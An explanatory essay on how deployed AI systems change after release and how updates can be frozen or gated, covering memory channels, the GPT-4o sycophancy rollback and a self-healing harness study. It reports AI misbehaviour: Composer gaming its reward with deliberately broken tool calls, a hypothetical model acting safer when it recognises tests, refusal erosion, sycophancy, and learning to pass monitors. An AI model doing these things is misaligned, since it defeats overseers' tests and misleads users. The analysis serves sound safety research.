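# Gating self-modification and learning in deployed AI systems

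## What can change in an AI system after release

An AI system built on a large language model has two parts, the model and the software around it. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which store what it learned in training. The software supplies the model's instructions, keeps notes from earlier sessions and runs the tools the model calls. Developers usually test the two parts together before release, but either can change afterwards. The developer can retrain the weights, a user can rewrite the instructions, and in several current products the system writes notes that alter how it works the next day.

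Researchers and developers disagree about how an AI system should change after release. Some would keep the system fixed between tested releases. Others would allow frequent changes, as long as a procedure outside the system tests each one. Some propose confining learning to records that people can read and delete, while others would let the system learn freely and rely on training to make its values last. Much of the disagreement is about where a change is stored and who triggers it.

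### One correction, several places to store it

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes six months of use of an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Suppose the programmers at one company use it every day. They install code libraries with a program called pnpm, but CodeBot keeps issuing commands for a rival program, npm, and they correct it each time.

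If nothing stores the correction, CodeBot repeats the mistake in the next session. CodeBot could save a note in a memory folder. A programmer could add a line to the instruction file that CodeBot loads at the start of each session, or write a short script that blocks every npm command, whatever the model produces. CodeBot's maker could also use each correction as negative feedback the next time it trains the model, which would spread the lesson across the model's weights and affect every customer.

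After six months, these choices leave the company with quite different systems. Anyone can find the note about pnpm in the memory folder and delete it, but nobody can locate the same lesson in the weights. The Oxford piece notes that an operator can delete a harmful document, but no one yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

### The update rule

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on sequences of linked workplace tasks, covers all these cases with one formula:

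(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

θ (theta) is the weights, and s is the persistent state, read broadly as everything outside the weights that carries over between tasks: memory, instructions, stored skills, tools and control code. New experience, e, consists of records of what the system did, what its tools returned, and any feedback or reward. U is the procedure that takes θ, s and e and returns new weights and a new persistent state, and n counts the rounds. An *update* is any lasting change to the weights or the persistent state. A conversation that changes neither after it ends is therefore not an update, no matter how much the model adapted during it.

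*Continual learning* is learning that goes on during deployment, from the system's own experience. In the formula, U keeps running after release. Many products run it with a *frozen model*, meaning one whose weights do not change while it is in use. The formula then reduces to:

Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁)

The weights stay the same and only the state changes. Behaviour can still change a good deal, because the model's output depends on the text it receives as well as on its weights. For example, adding one line about pnpm to CodeBot's state will change the commands it issues, even though its model is frozen.

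The term "continual learning" is used inconsistently, which can mislead. The Oxford piece uses it only for changes to the weights and treats memory features separately. *Continual Learning Exam* includes both. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field now largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context, the text available to a model. A company can therefore truthfully say that its model does not learn from users even if its product does.

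U has a subscript because the update procedure can also change. Suppose CodeBot's instructions contain the line "save a note only after the same correction has come up twice". Deleting that line alters every later update, even though it teaches CodeBot nothing about code. *Continual Learning Exam* uses the term recursive self-improvement for retained changes that improve how the system generates, evaluates or carries out later improvements. The term does not cover gaining knowledge under a fixed procedure.

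### The channels

A change can enter through five channels, which differ in who can inspect it and how far it spreads.

| Channel | Who can read it | How to undo a change | Which copies share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nobody directly | The developer restores an earlier version; removing a single lesson is unreliable | Every copy running that version |
| Memory | Usually the user, as text | Delete the entry | One user, one machine or a whole project team, depending on the product |
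| Instructions and skills | Anyone with access to the files | Edit the file or restore an older one | One user, a team or an organisation |
| Tools and control code | Anyone with access to the code | Restore the older code | Every installation with the same settings |
| Reward signal | The developer | Rewrite it and retrain; weights trained on the old signal keep its effects until then | Every copy trained on it |

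Developers save successive versions of the weights as checkpoints and can return a system to an earlier one, which is called a *rollback*. A rollback removes a bad change to the weights, but it also discards everything else the system learned after that checkpoint. Some training methods change fewer weights. *Adaptation of Agentic AI*, a survey by Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), describes low-rank adaptation, which typically updates under 1% of a model's weights and matches the quality of full retraining. Updating fewer weights takes less compute, but the change is no easier to interpret.

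Memory in current coding assistants is mostly text. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, describes a folder of notes that the agent writes for itself from a user's corrections. The user can read, edit or delete any of them. The folder stays on one machine and covers one repository (a project's store of code). At the start of each session, the agent loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever limit comes first, and it opens the other notes when it needs them. By contrast, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory*, a fact that GitHub's assistant Copilot stores about a repository is available to every user who has the memory feature there, so one programmer's session can change how the assistant behaves for a colleague.

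An AI system's memory is often stored as text, but it can also be stored as numbers. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes MemoryLLM, a research system that attaches a pool of numerical memory to a fixed model and rewrites the pool as information arrives. A user could not read this pool, just as they could not read the model's weights.

People write most instruction files and share them as they share code. Skills are stored procedures for recurring tasks, such as preparing a release. Both reach the model as text, which it may not follow. Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Code tries to follow its instruction file but that strict compliance is not guaranteed. Control code takes effect regardless of the model's output. In Claude Code, for example, a hook is a command that runs at a fixed point in the agent's work, such as before each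 use of a tool, and can block an action. The script against npm is a change to control code. Tools belong in the same channel as control code because a new tool extends what the system can do, whereas a note only affects what it tends to do. Tools and skills can overlap. Hou and colleagues cite Voyager, an agent that writes working code, stores it as a skill and calls it again in later tasks.

The reward signal, the score that training pushes a model to raise, is the channel least visible to users. In the formula, it belongs to the experience e and the procedure U. A change to it has no effect until the next round of training, but the effect can be large. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor trains its coding model Composer on users' reactions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it could not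 be penalised for code it did not write. Training therefore favoured asking the user a clarifying question over attempting a risky edit, and the rate of edits began to fall. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward function. In an earlier, similar fault, the pipeline discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer could avoid a bad score on a hard task by deliberately making a broken call.

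Updates through any of these channels can also be legible or bounded. A *legible update* is one that a person can read and understand, such as a note in plain text. A *bounded update* cannot take the system further than a set distance from the version that was tested. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that the risks of learning after release are much more severe when updates are unbounded and inscrutable, and that memories shared across many copies add to those risks if nobody can read them. It treats all these properties as matters of degree. An update can also have one property without the other. A folder of readable notes can grow until the assistant behaves quite unlike the tested version. A developer could keep an unreadable change to the weights within a narrow limit, if it had a good measure of distance. Some researchers hold that safety tests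 expire because of *drift*, the gradual departure of a system's behaviour from that of the tested version.

### Who starts an update

Traditionally, the developer initiates changes. It collects feedback over some months, then trains, tests and releases a new version. The model stays frozen between releases.

An automatic pipeline fed by users can shorten this cycle to hours. Cursor's takes about five hours. It collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from people's work with the current checkpoint, converts their reactions into rewards, and uses those rewards to adjust all the weights. Cursor then runs the new checkpoint against a set of evaluations and deploys it if they show no significant regression. Jackson and colleagues report that, in a live comparison on Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied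 follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. No single user decides to change the model, and most probably do not know that they contribute.

The evaluation step is a *gate*, a procedure outside the learning system that determines whether a proposed update is kept. A person can also serve as a gate. GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion scope and the Copilot CLI* (2026) describes a permission prompt for storing a memory, which now shows whether the entry will be a private preference or a fact visible to all contributors. Copilot also checks a stored fact against the current code before relying on it. This check is useful but weaker as a gate, because the system that learned the fact does the checking, and only after storing it.

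The third possible initiator is the system itself. *Self-modification* is an update that the system writes or sets off. It is usually modest, though research extends to models that edit their own weights. Claude Code, for example, decides as it works whether information would be useful in a future session, and if so writes it down. *Continual Learning Exam* ranks agents in five tiers by how much of the learning process they direct. In the lowest tier, fixed rules determine what the agent learns from and when. In the next, the agent makes those decisions itself, within goals that people supply. In the top tier, it also sets its own research goals. *Continual Learning Exam* places Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's coding agent Codex in the lowest tier, with early signs of the next.

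A person and the system often both play a part in initiating an update. When a programmer tells Claude Code to remember that the project uses pnpm, the person triggers the update and the system writes it. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, Codex summarises earlier sessions in the background once they have been idle for long enough, so no one has to request each note. Users can, however, exclude sessions that drew on web searches or other outside material, which limits the experience that reaches U without changing the procedure.

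### Learning a fact and changing an objective

Anthropic's documentation gives two examples of things a user might ask Claude Code to remember: that certain tests require a local copy of Redis, a database program, and that it should always use pnpm, never npm. The agent saves both notes in the same folder, but only the first is a factual claim, which running the tests will confirm or refute. The second is a preference, so nothing in the code could prove it wrong.

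A system's *objective* can change after release. The term covers the written instructions that steer the system, the reward signal that steers its training, and the values that training instilled. A changed objective can redirect work that the system otherwise does well, and the system may give no sign of trouble because nothing has failed by the new standard. A factual error, by contrast, mainly affects the tasks that depend on that fact, and failures in those tasks tend to expose it.

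In practice, facts are hard to separate from instructions. Anthropic advises users to restrict their instruction file to "facts" but includes "always do X" rules among them. A note that a user dislikes being asked for confirmation reads as a fact about that user, but it also works as an instruction to stop asking.

When a system learns by updating its weights, learning a fact and changing its objective can be the same change. In one of the Oxford scenarios, users object when CodeBot refuses a request, saying that they are security professionals, and many of them are. A model trained on user satisfaction learns that people who object are usually legitimate. That may be accurate, but over thousands of conversations it also makes CodeBot less likely to refuse, which is a change in its values that no one chose. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* makes the general point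 by analogy with human work, where people paid by the billable hour can become less honest about their time and people who sell for a living often become better at manipulation. Both arguments are thought experiments and do not measure how often this happens, but they show that a rule allowing a system to learn facts but not to alter its objective would need some way of telling the two apart.

### Which channels are open now

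Memory, instructions, skills and tools can all change after release in current coding products. OpenAI's *Customization* lists each of them as a layer of Codex that a team can adapt. Companies differ on whether memory is on by default. Claude Code takes notes automatically unless the user turns this off, and GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) announced the same default for individual subscribers in March. OpenAI leaves memories off in Codex until a user enables them, and at launch did not offer them in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland. Companies agree more on what memory should not hold. OpenAI tells teams to keep mandatory rules in instruction files or documentation, and Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* gives similar advice about requirements that a team has reviewed. Copilot's stored entries also expire after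 28 days without use, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory*.

Models that update their weights during a conversation and keep the changes afterwards are still mostly a research subject. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, describes continual-learning models as toys, far below the scale of a consumer release. It names the main obstacle as catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what the network knew before. The Oxford piece likewise says that continual learning at scale has not reached frontier models. Cursor's pipeline does update the weights of a commercial model from live use, but in batches, with a gate, and each checkpoint stays frozen while it serves users.

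The channels can also feed into one another. Chronicle, a Codex feature that builds memories from what is on a user's screen, stores them as local text files. According to OpenAI's *Chronicle*, the contents of these files may also help improve the company's models if the user's settings allow it. A note stored in a deletable file could therefore influence later weights, and deleting the file would not remove that influence.

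It is still unsettled how far a system can get by changing only its state. *Continual Learning Exam* tested 17 combinations of model and agent software on 120 tasks of five levels each, with the weights frozen and the memory carried forward. The best combination, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure. An agent can fail a level because it forgot an earlier lesson or because the work was too hard, and these figures don't separate the two. Hou and colleagues also see a structural limit. They say knowledge kept further from the weights is easier to write and interpret, but the system recalls it less reliably. They also say a summary can drop the reason behind a decision, so that the system undoes the decision in a later session. They expect harder tasks to push learning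 back from the context towards memory and the weights.

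## The case for freezing the system between tested releases

People who favour freezing want developers to keep strictly to the usual order of development, in which they train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate the frozen version and then deploy it. The system would learn nothing lasting between releases, and every update, however small, would wait for the next tested release.

The freeze ensures that people use the same system that evaluators tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with a government institute that tests models before release. The institute evaluates a model, M, and reports on its capabilities and risks, and the developer then deploys M. The report applies to the system people use only because M has not changed since the evaluations. The institute tested (θ₀, s₀), the weights and persistent state on the day of the test. If the update rule U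 keeps running after release, users in round n have (θₙ, sₙ), and they cannot learn from the report how far that is from (θ₀, s₀).

Developers now freeze their models in large part because of technical limits. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) attributes the fact that current models are largely static to catastrophic forgetting. According to Transformer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected this problem to remain a major bottleneck for more than a few years, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that it might be easier than it looks. If Amodei is right, developers will have to decide whether to keep freezing their models once they no longer need to.

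### Separating learning from use

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) made freezing a system between releases part of a general design for advanced AI before the current products existed. Drexler argued that learning and competence are separable, whereas much writing on AI risk at the time pictured a single agent that rewrites itself as it acts in the world. A scientist who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve hard problems, and an agent trained with rewards keeps performing after the rewards stop. Each released version of an AI system can therefore be a "fixed, stable software object", while learning takes place in a separate development process.

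In Drexler's scheme, many deployed copies send data from their use to a central development service, which builds an upgraded version, tests it and deploys it. His example was self-driving cars, where a development team can draw on millions of miles of driving a day, far more than any one car could learn from. He thought this would usually produce better and safer systems than self-modification. Perhaps its most important advantage, in his view, was that stable products built for specific purposes are well suited to extensive testing before release. This advantage applies more to a translation service than to a general-purpose assistant, whose developer has no short list of uses to test.

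In control engineering, an open-loop system carries out its plan regardless of the results, while a closed-loop system measures the results and adjusts. A frozen model is open-loop with respect to its own improvement, so someone else has to decide to improve it, which gives people a chance to object.

### How learning in use weakens other safeguards

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, from a 2026 series of posts by the research group Aether, argues that safety measures currently have a "last-mover advantage". Developers apply them after the model has finished learning, so no later learning can undo them. Learning after release removes that advantage and affects each safeguard differently.

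If a system keeps learning after it is tested, the test results can stop being valid. Suppose evaluators found that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security flaws and writes secure code by default. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes three ways these findings could stop being true over six months of learning. Capability drift occurs when security researchers discuss flaws with CodeBot for legitimate reasons and it becomes better at exploiting them. Refusal erosion occurs when users object to refusals and gradually make CodeBot less likely to refuse. CodeBot could also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions typical of an evaluation and behave more cautiously when tested than in ordinary use.

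Capability drift and refusal erosion make old test results obsolete, but evaluators could discover both by testing again. Learning to recognise tests is worse, because it would distort the new results too. All three changes can happen without an attacker, because CodeBot's safety training is stored in the same weights that it updates when it learns about code, and nothing protects that training from the updates. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* adds that malicious users could cause such changes deliberately by feeding a learning model poisoned data. The Oxford scenarios are hypothetical, but researchers have measured losses of safe behaviour after ordinary retraining.

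Freezing the weights alone would not fully solve the testing problem. Automated tools such as Petri can now put a model through thousands of test scenarios, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that such testing becomes much harder once an agent carries months of memory. A developer could fabricate a memory of the same size, but would struggle to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that months of real work produce. A strict freeze would therefore also have to cover the persistent state, which would take away the memory features that coding products now offer users. The Aether post expresses cautious optimism that ordinary tests will still generalise well enough where memory is text and updates are sufficiently bounded.

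Learning in use can also defeat the filtering of training data. Some developers remove dangerous material before training so that the model never learns it. A frozen model may still encounter that material in use, but it can process only a limited amount at a time and, without a memory, retains none of it after the session. A system that learns continually could accumulate what the filter removed. A second filter could screen what the system learns from after release, but harmful patterns are harder to detect when the material arrives piece by piece. By contrast, a company that lets customers retrain its model can inspect a customer's whole dataset at once. The Aether post cites O'Brien and colleagues (2025) as evidence that filtering is currently the strongest defence against malicious retraining, and predicts that this defence will lapse for systems that keep learning.

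Monitoring has a similar weakness. Many developers run a separate program, a monitor, that checks a system's outputs for signs of harm. If a system that is still learning receives the monitor's results, it may learn from them to pass the monitor's checks without becoming safer, whereas a frozen model cannot learn from the results.

Model cards and accident investigations depend on fixed versions too. A model card is published with a release and lists the model's capabilities and limitations. If the model changes with every conversation, the card is soon out of date, and it is unclear when the developer should write a new one. The Oxford piece considers whether a model becomes a new version after one million interactions or ten million, and finds no natural boundary. If CodeBot produced malware in its sixth month, investigators would have to work out whether the cause was the original training,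 later learning or both. With a frozen release, they could at least run the version that failed.

### Why not simply test again?

Stephanie Chan's lecture slides, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, give two reasons why it is difficult to keep retesting a system as it learns. Current evaluations cost too much to run continually, as does the training that first gives a model its desired behaviour. The system can also learn from frequent tests and adapt to the tests themselves.

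The difficulty grows with the number of systems. Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company with its own model that updates every minute, or half the world's adults with a personal assistant that keeps learning about them. An institute that now tests one model before release would have hundreds of models to test in the first case and billions of assistants in the second.

Developers can also use less demanding checks, such as running classifiers on a system's outputs during use or testing whether its behaviour stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. A self-driving car, for example, should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even if the laws have changed since its release. Chan notes that nobody has yet applied these methods to continual learning, and she doubts that they would be sufficient. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests looking inside the model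 to check whether the mechanisms that produce refusals are still intact after the latest batch of updates. This might reveal damage before it shows in the model's behaviour, but current methods assume a fixed model.

Good performance after an update does not show that a system is still safe. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI models that predict how their surroundings will change, separates adaptation from "assurance renewal", or deciding whether an earlier safety claim still applies to the changed system. Suppose a warehouse robot adapts to a new floor and completes more deliveries. The adaptation has worked, but nobody has shown that the robot still stops in time when a person steps in front of it.

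The survey examines which certificates, timing limits and test cases a given change invalidates. It lists freezing as one of several responses to warning signs, along with restoring a checkpoint, narrowing the conditions of use and calling for human review. It does not conclude that systems should never learn in use. I think the argument about safeguards supports this weaker position better than it supports a standing freeze.

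If a system stores what it learns as readable text, a filter can inspect it, which would preserve some of the safeguards. The case for freezing everything therefore depends on whether narrower limits on learning would work.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A faulty update can also pass through training, freezing, testing and release. In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

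OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

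Before release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of abilities such as mathematics and coding, and of personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. It also tried the new version on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions in live use, and those users seemed to like it. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

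The clearest warning came from the experienced staff whom OpenAI asks to talk to each new model. Some of them reported that this one felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and launched the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and internal signals that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company tried to reduce the harm quickly by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

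This episode supports one part of the case for freezing, which is that a faulty release can be reversed. OpenAI still had the earlier version, knew when the new one had gone out and had a list of its changes. It could restore the old behaviour for everyone without first understanding the fault. If GPT-4o had been learning separately from each user, the company would have had no single release to reverse.

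The episode is less encouraging about the tests. A release gate can stop a problem only if someone has thought to measure it or is willing to act without a measurement. The A/B test was also flawed because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal it had just added to the training. A model trained to win approval was likely to do well on that test, so the favourable result was weak evidence that the update was good.

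GPT-4o's fault, like CodeBot's refusal erosion, probably arose in part from training on user satisfaction. Freezing confined the effect to a dated release, which made it easier to find and reverse, but did not remove that pressure from training. The release also brought the same fault to many people at once, because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI responded by promising stricter checks before release. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let some users try certain versions early and to announce even subtle updates.

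*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes a different improvement, which is to simulate a candidate model's deployment on a representative set of real conversations. Developers often choose test prompts because they are difficult or adversarial, so the results may be a poor guide to how a model will behave in everyday use. With a simulated deployment, they can predict how often a problem will occur and check the prediction after release. This method might have shown how common sycophancy would be in GPT-4o, but only if OpenAI had looked for it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that testing before release cannot fully anticipate behaviour in complex social settings, and OpenAI likewise concluded that real use helps reveal subtle problems. Even a frozen system therefore needs monitoring after release.

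### What freezing costs users

A frozen model becomes outdated. If CodeBot's training ended in January, it has no information about a code library released in March. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay by Patel, argues that developers are wasting their best data, because they find out what people want from a model and which mistakes it tends to make only when it is in use. Patel estimates that serving users takes 30–50% of a laboratory's computing power, and complains that this work does almost nothing to improve the model. He also argues that some skills, such as building a business or winning a court case, are hard to teach in a simulator, so a model would have to learn them from scarce real-world experience.

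Delaying updates can also make a system less safe. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that reinforcement-learning systems should keep learning after deployment, accepts that developers can test a fixed system more thoroughly. But it says that as the world changes, a fixed system either degrades or needs people to intervene, and both carry risks. The Aether post suggests that if an agent misbehaves in an unfamiliar situation, a developer might fix the problem more robustly by retraining it quickly than by adding a line to its instructions.

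Regular releases answer part of this objection. Drexler's central development service would use experience from deployment to improve the next version, and Cursor's five-hour cycle shows that releases can be frequent. The objection is therefore strongest where a system cannot safely wait for the next release. Pooled releases are also poorly suited to local knowledge. One company's preference for pnpm does not justify changing a model that serves every customer, and a strict freeze would also prevent CodeBot from saving that preference as a note.

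*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers it somewhat unlikely that companies will offer the public systems with unbounded, opaque updates. It finds it plausible that they will keep such systems mostly internal and release frozen snapshots as often as they can test them thoroughly. This arrangement might not last if freely learning systems proved much more capable, or if others released them openly, because competitors would then have a reason to stop freezing their own.

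## The case for an outside gate on each update

People who favour an outside gate would let a system propose changes to itself, as long as something it cannot edit decides which changes to keep. They accept the main premise of the case for freezing, that test results apply only to the version tested, but they would test each update as it arises instead of holding it for the next release. CodeBot could then learn something in the morning and use it in the afternoon.

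Proposing an update and judging it are separate jobs because a system that has just failed at a task is in a good position to suggest a fix but not to evaluate it. It has a full record of what went wrong, but that record covers a single failure. The fix may make the system worse at tasks it used to do well, and the system will not discover this unless something makes it repeat them. A system that judges its own updates could also lower the standard for accepting them. In the update formula, the gate is a part of U that the system cannot rewrite.

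### The steps of a gated update

Suppose CodeBot changes a setting in a company's payment service, but the service keeps running with the old setting. CodeBot proposes a new instruction for itself, "restart the payment service after every configuration change". A full gated pathway would take this proposal through seven steps.

1. Proposal: CodeBot submits the rule together with a record of the failure that prompted it. It does not add the rule to its own instructions.
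2. Isolation: a second copy of CodeBot runs with the rule in a test environment, cut off from the live payment service. The copy that programmers use stays as it was.
3. Replay: the second copy repeats the task that failed, along with some protected cases, which are recorded tasks that CodeBot handled well. The gate compares its scores with and without the rule.
4. Human sign-off: an engineer reads the rule and the scores. Restarting a payment service can interrupt customers' purchases, so this rule needs a person's approval, whereas a note about pnpm probably doesn't.
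5. Limited release: one team uses CodeBot with the rule for a week before anyone else does.
6. Log entry: the gate records the rule, its scores, the approver and the date.
7. Rollback: if the rule causes trouble later, the company restores the version from before the log entry.

The automatic tests come before the engineer's review because reviewers have limited time, and a rule that fails on replay never needs to reach them. The limited release is meant to catch faults that no recorded task contains. It only helps if the company judges it by a suitable measure, as OpenAI found when it tried the sycophantic GPT-4o on a small group of users who liked it. The log matters more here than for ordinary releases because a system that learns every day could accumulate hundreds of updates, and someone has to work out which one to remove. Even with a good log, rollback only restores the system and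 does not bring back a deleted database or recall an email.

### The Self-Healing Harness

In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built and tested a gate of this kind for written rules. The harness is software that surrounds an ordinary agent. The model's weights stay fixed, and the agent learns by writing itself plain-text rules, such as a reminder to check a file path before deleting anything. The harness has four stages, called Detect, Notice, Heal and Validate.

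In the Detect stage, an evaluation service scores each of the agent's turns from 0 to 1, largely by using language models as judges. It continuously tracks progress on the task and coherence. A low score halfway through a long job may only mean that the job is unfinished, so the harness looks at how the scores change over time. It raises a flag if ten turns pass without a gain of at least 0.02 while the best score so far is below 0.5, or if a score falls more than 0.15 below its earlier peak. A flag triggers a check of whether the agent called the right tools with the right inputs in the latest turn. If this check confirms a fault, the harness saves the session to replay later.

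In the Notice stage, the harness posts its finding in a workspace outside the conversation, and the notice enters the agent's context only when the agent fetches it. In the Heal stage, the agent reads the notice, inspects the faulty turn and writes a candidate rule. In the Validate stage, the gate determines whether the rule is kept after the current trial.

The agent can read and write rules and act on them, but it has no tool for editing the evaluation service, the gate, the collection of saved sessions or the record of which rules passed and why. Tayebati and colleagues assumed this boundary would hold and did not test whether an agent could get round it.

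The design also departs from the full pathway by putting a candidate rule in force during its trial, because the harness may need to test it on real work. The agent can therefore act on a rule before the gate approves it, which the isolation step is meant to prevent.

### The admission rule

To test a candidate, the harness replays up to three sessions that failed in the way the rule is meant to fix, and up to two protected cases. It scores each session again with the rule in place. Write Δⱼ(sᵢ) for the change in measure j when the harness replays session i. The gate keeps the rule if both of these conditions hold:

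Δ(sᵢ) ≥ 0.05 on the target measure, for at least one failed session i

Δⱼ(sᵢ) > −0.05, for every replayed session i and every measure j

The gate rejects an update if any measure drops by 0.05 or more in any replayed session, however large the gains elsewhere.

To see how the two conditions interact, suppose CodeBot often declares a job finished while some of the project's tests still fail. It first proposes the rule "run the full test suite after every edit". When the gate rejects that, it proposes "after an edit, run the tests for the files you changed".

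| Replayed session | Measure | Without a rule | With "run the full suite" | With "run the tests for changed files" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, failed | Task completion | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| B, failed | Task completion | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| C, protected | Task completion | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| D, protected | Correct tool calls | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The first rule helps more with the original problem, raising session A's score by 0.22. But the full suite is slow, and in session C CodeBot uses up its turns waiting for it and leaves the job half done. Session C's score drops by 0.15, so the gate rejects the rule. The second rule raises session A's score by 0.18 and lowers no session's score by more than 0.01, so the gate keeps it. The gate would have rejected the second rule too if it had lowered session C's score to 0.75, a drop of exactly 0.05.

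The first rule would have passed if the harness had replayed only sessions A, B and D, without session C. The harness does not choose protected cases for their relevance to the proposed rule. It saves a session only after confirming a fault in it, so the collection never includes sessions in which CodeBot did everything right. Within each saved session, the harness protects the measures that came out well.

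### When replay is impossible

Some tasks are impractical to replay. To replay a command-line task, for example, the harness would have to rebuild the whole computing environment. For these tasks, the harness runs a forward trial instead, putting the rule into use and monitoring the next three sessions. The rule passes if the original fault disappears, or if the share of sessions with that fault falls by at least 0.05 from its earlier level. If there is no earlier record, the harness counts the fault as having occurred in every earlier session.

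The forward trial is a much easier test to pass. Suppose a fault occurs at random in 30% of sessions, the harness has no earlier record of it, and the agent proposes a rule that has no effect. The rule fails only if the fault appears in all three trial sessions, which has a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7%, so it passes about 97% of the time. If the harness had an accurate record of the 30% rate, the rule would need three sessions in a row without the fault, and it would still pass 34% of the time. The forward trial also has no protected cases, so it cannot detect damage to other work.

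The experimental results are consistent with this account. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks where replay was unavailable, the harness kept all 70 rules that the agents proposed.

Rules that are harmless individually may conflict when combined, so the harness also replays all its saved sessions with every accepted rule in place. The set of rules fails if any session drops by 0.05 or more on any measure, regardless of improvements elsewhere.

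### What the gate caught

Tayebati and colleagues compared 16 pairs of runs. In each pair, the same agent did the same tasks in the same order, once with the harness and once without. They used two models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, AppWorld, and the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench. AppWorld sets long jobs across simulated apps, and τ²-bench tests agents that use tools while talking to a customer. The agents attempted each task four times.

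The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate rejected 1,062 (46%). Replay accounted for 383 of the rejections. In 172 of these cases, the rule had not improved the failure that prompted it. In the other 211 (55%), the rule had fixed that failure but damaged something that used to work. A gate that checked only whether a rule fixed the original failure would have accepted all 211.

This is the study's best evidence for protected cases, since it shows that an agent's genuine attempts to improve often do harm elsewhere. However, the 55% is a share of rejections. Replay also approved about 420 rules, so the harmful fixes made up roughly a quarter of all replay decisions. That count includes only the harmful fixes that the gate detected, using at most two protected cases per test. The number of harmful rules that got past the gate is unknown, so the study gives no *false acceptance rate*, the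 share of harmful updates that a gate lets through.

That rate may well be substantial, because most of the accepted rules entered by the easier route, a forward trial. This route accounts for some 820 of the 1,244 rules the harness kept, or two-thirds, and replay for the other 420 or so. The airline tasks also had a set-up error. The researchers set replay length in agent turns, but the benchmark counted individual messages, so many replays stopped before they reached the behaviour in question.

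The agents did somewhat better with the harness. The average task-completion score was higher in all 16 pairs, and the share of tasks that an agent completed on all four attempts rose in 12 pairs and stayed the same in the other four. Most of the gains were small, and only two were statistically distinguishable from zero. In the comparison with more tasks of those two, which used 166 AppWorld tasks, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. The harness also made each attempt 1.7 to 7 times slower, mainly because the agent waits for its scores after each turn, and it raised total spending by 72%.

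These gains can't be credited to the gate, because the runs without the harness had no self-written rules at all. The comparison shows the benefit of learning with a gate over not learning. To isolate the gate's contribution, the researchers would need a third set of runs in which every proposed rule took effect immediately. They describe this experiment in detail but say they did not run it. Agents without a gate might learn faster, and the extra learning might outweigh the damage, though the 211 harmful fixes make this less likely.

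### Good rules that add up to a worse agent

In one set of runs on AppWorld, the agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna began 0.017 ahead of the version without the harness but was 0.016 behind by the last quarter of the tasks. Over the same period, the average number of active rules, all of which had passed the gate, grew from 13 to 70. The agent went from reading one and a half times as much text per turn as the version without the harness to reading two and a half times as much.

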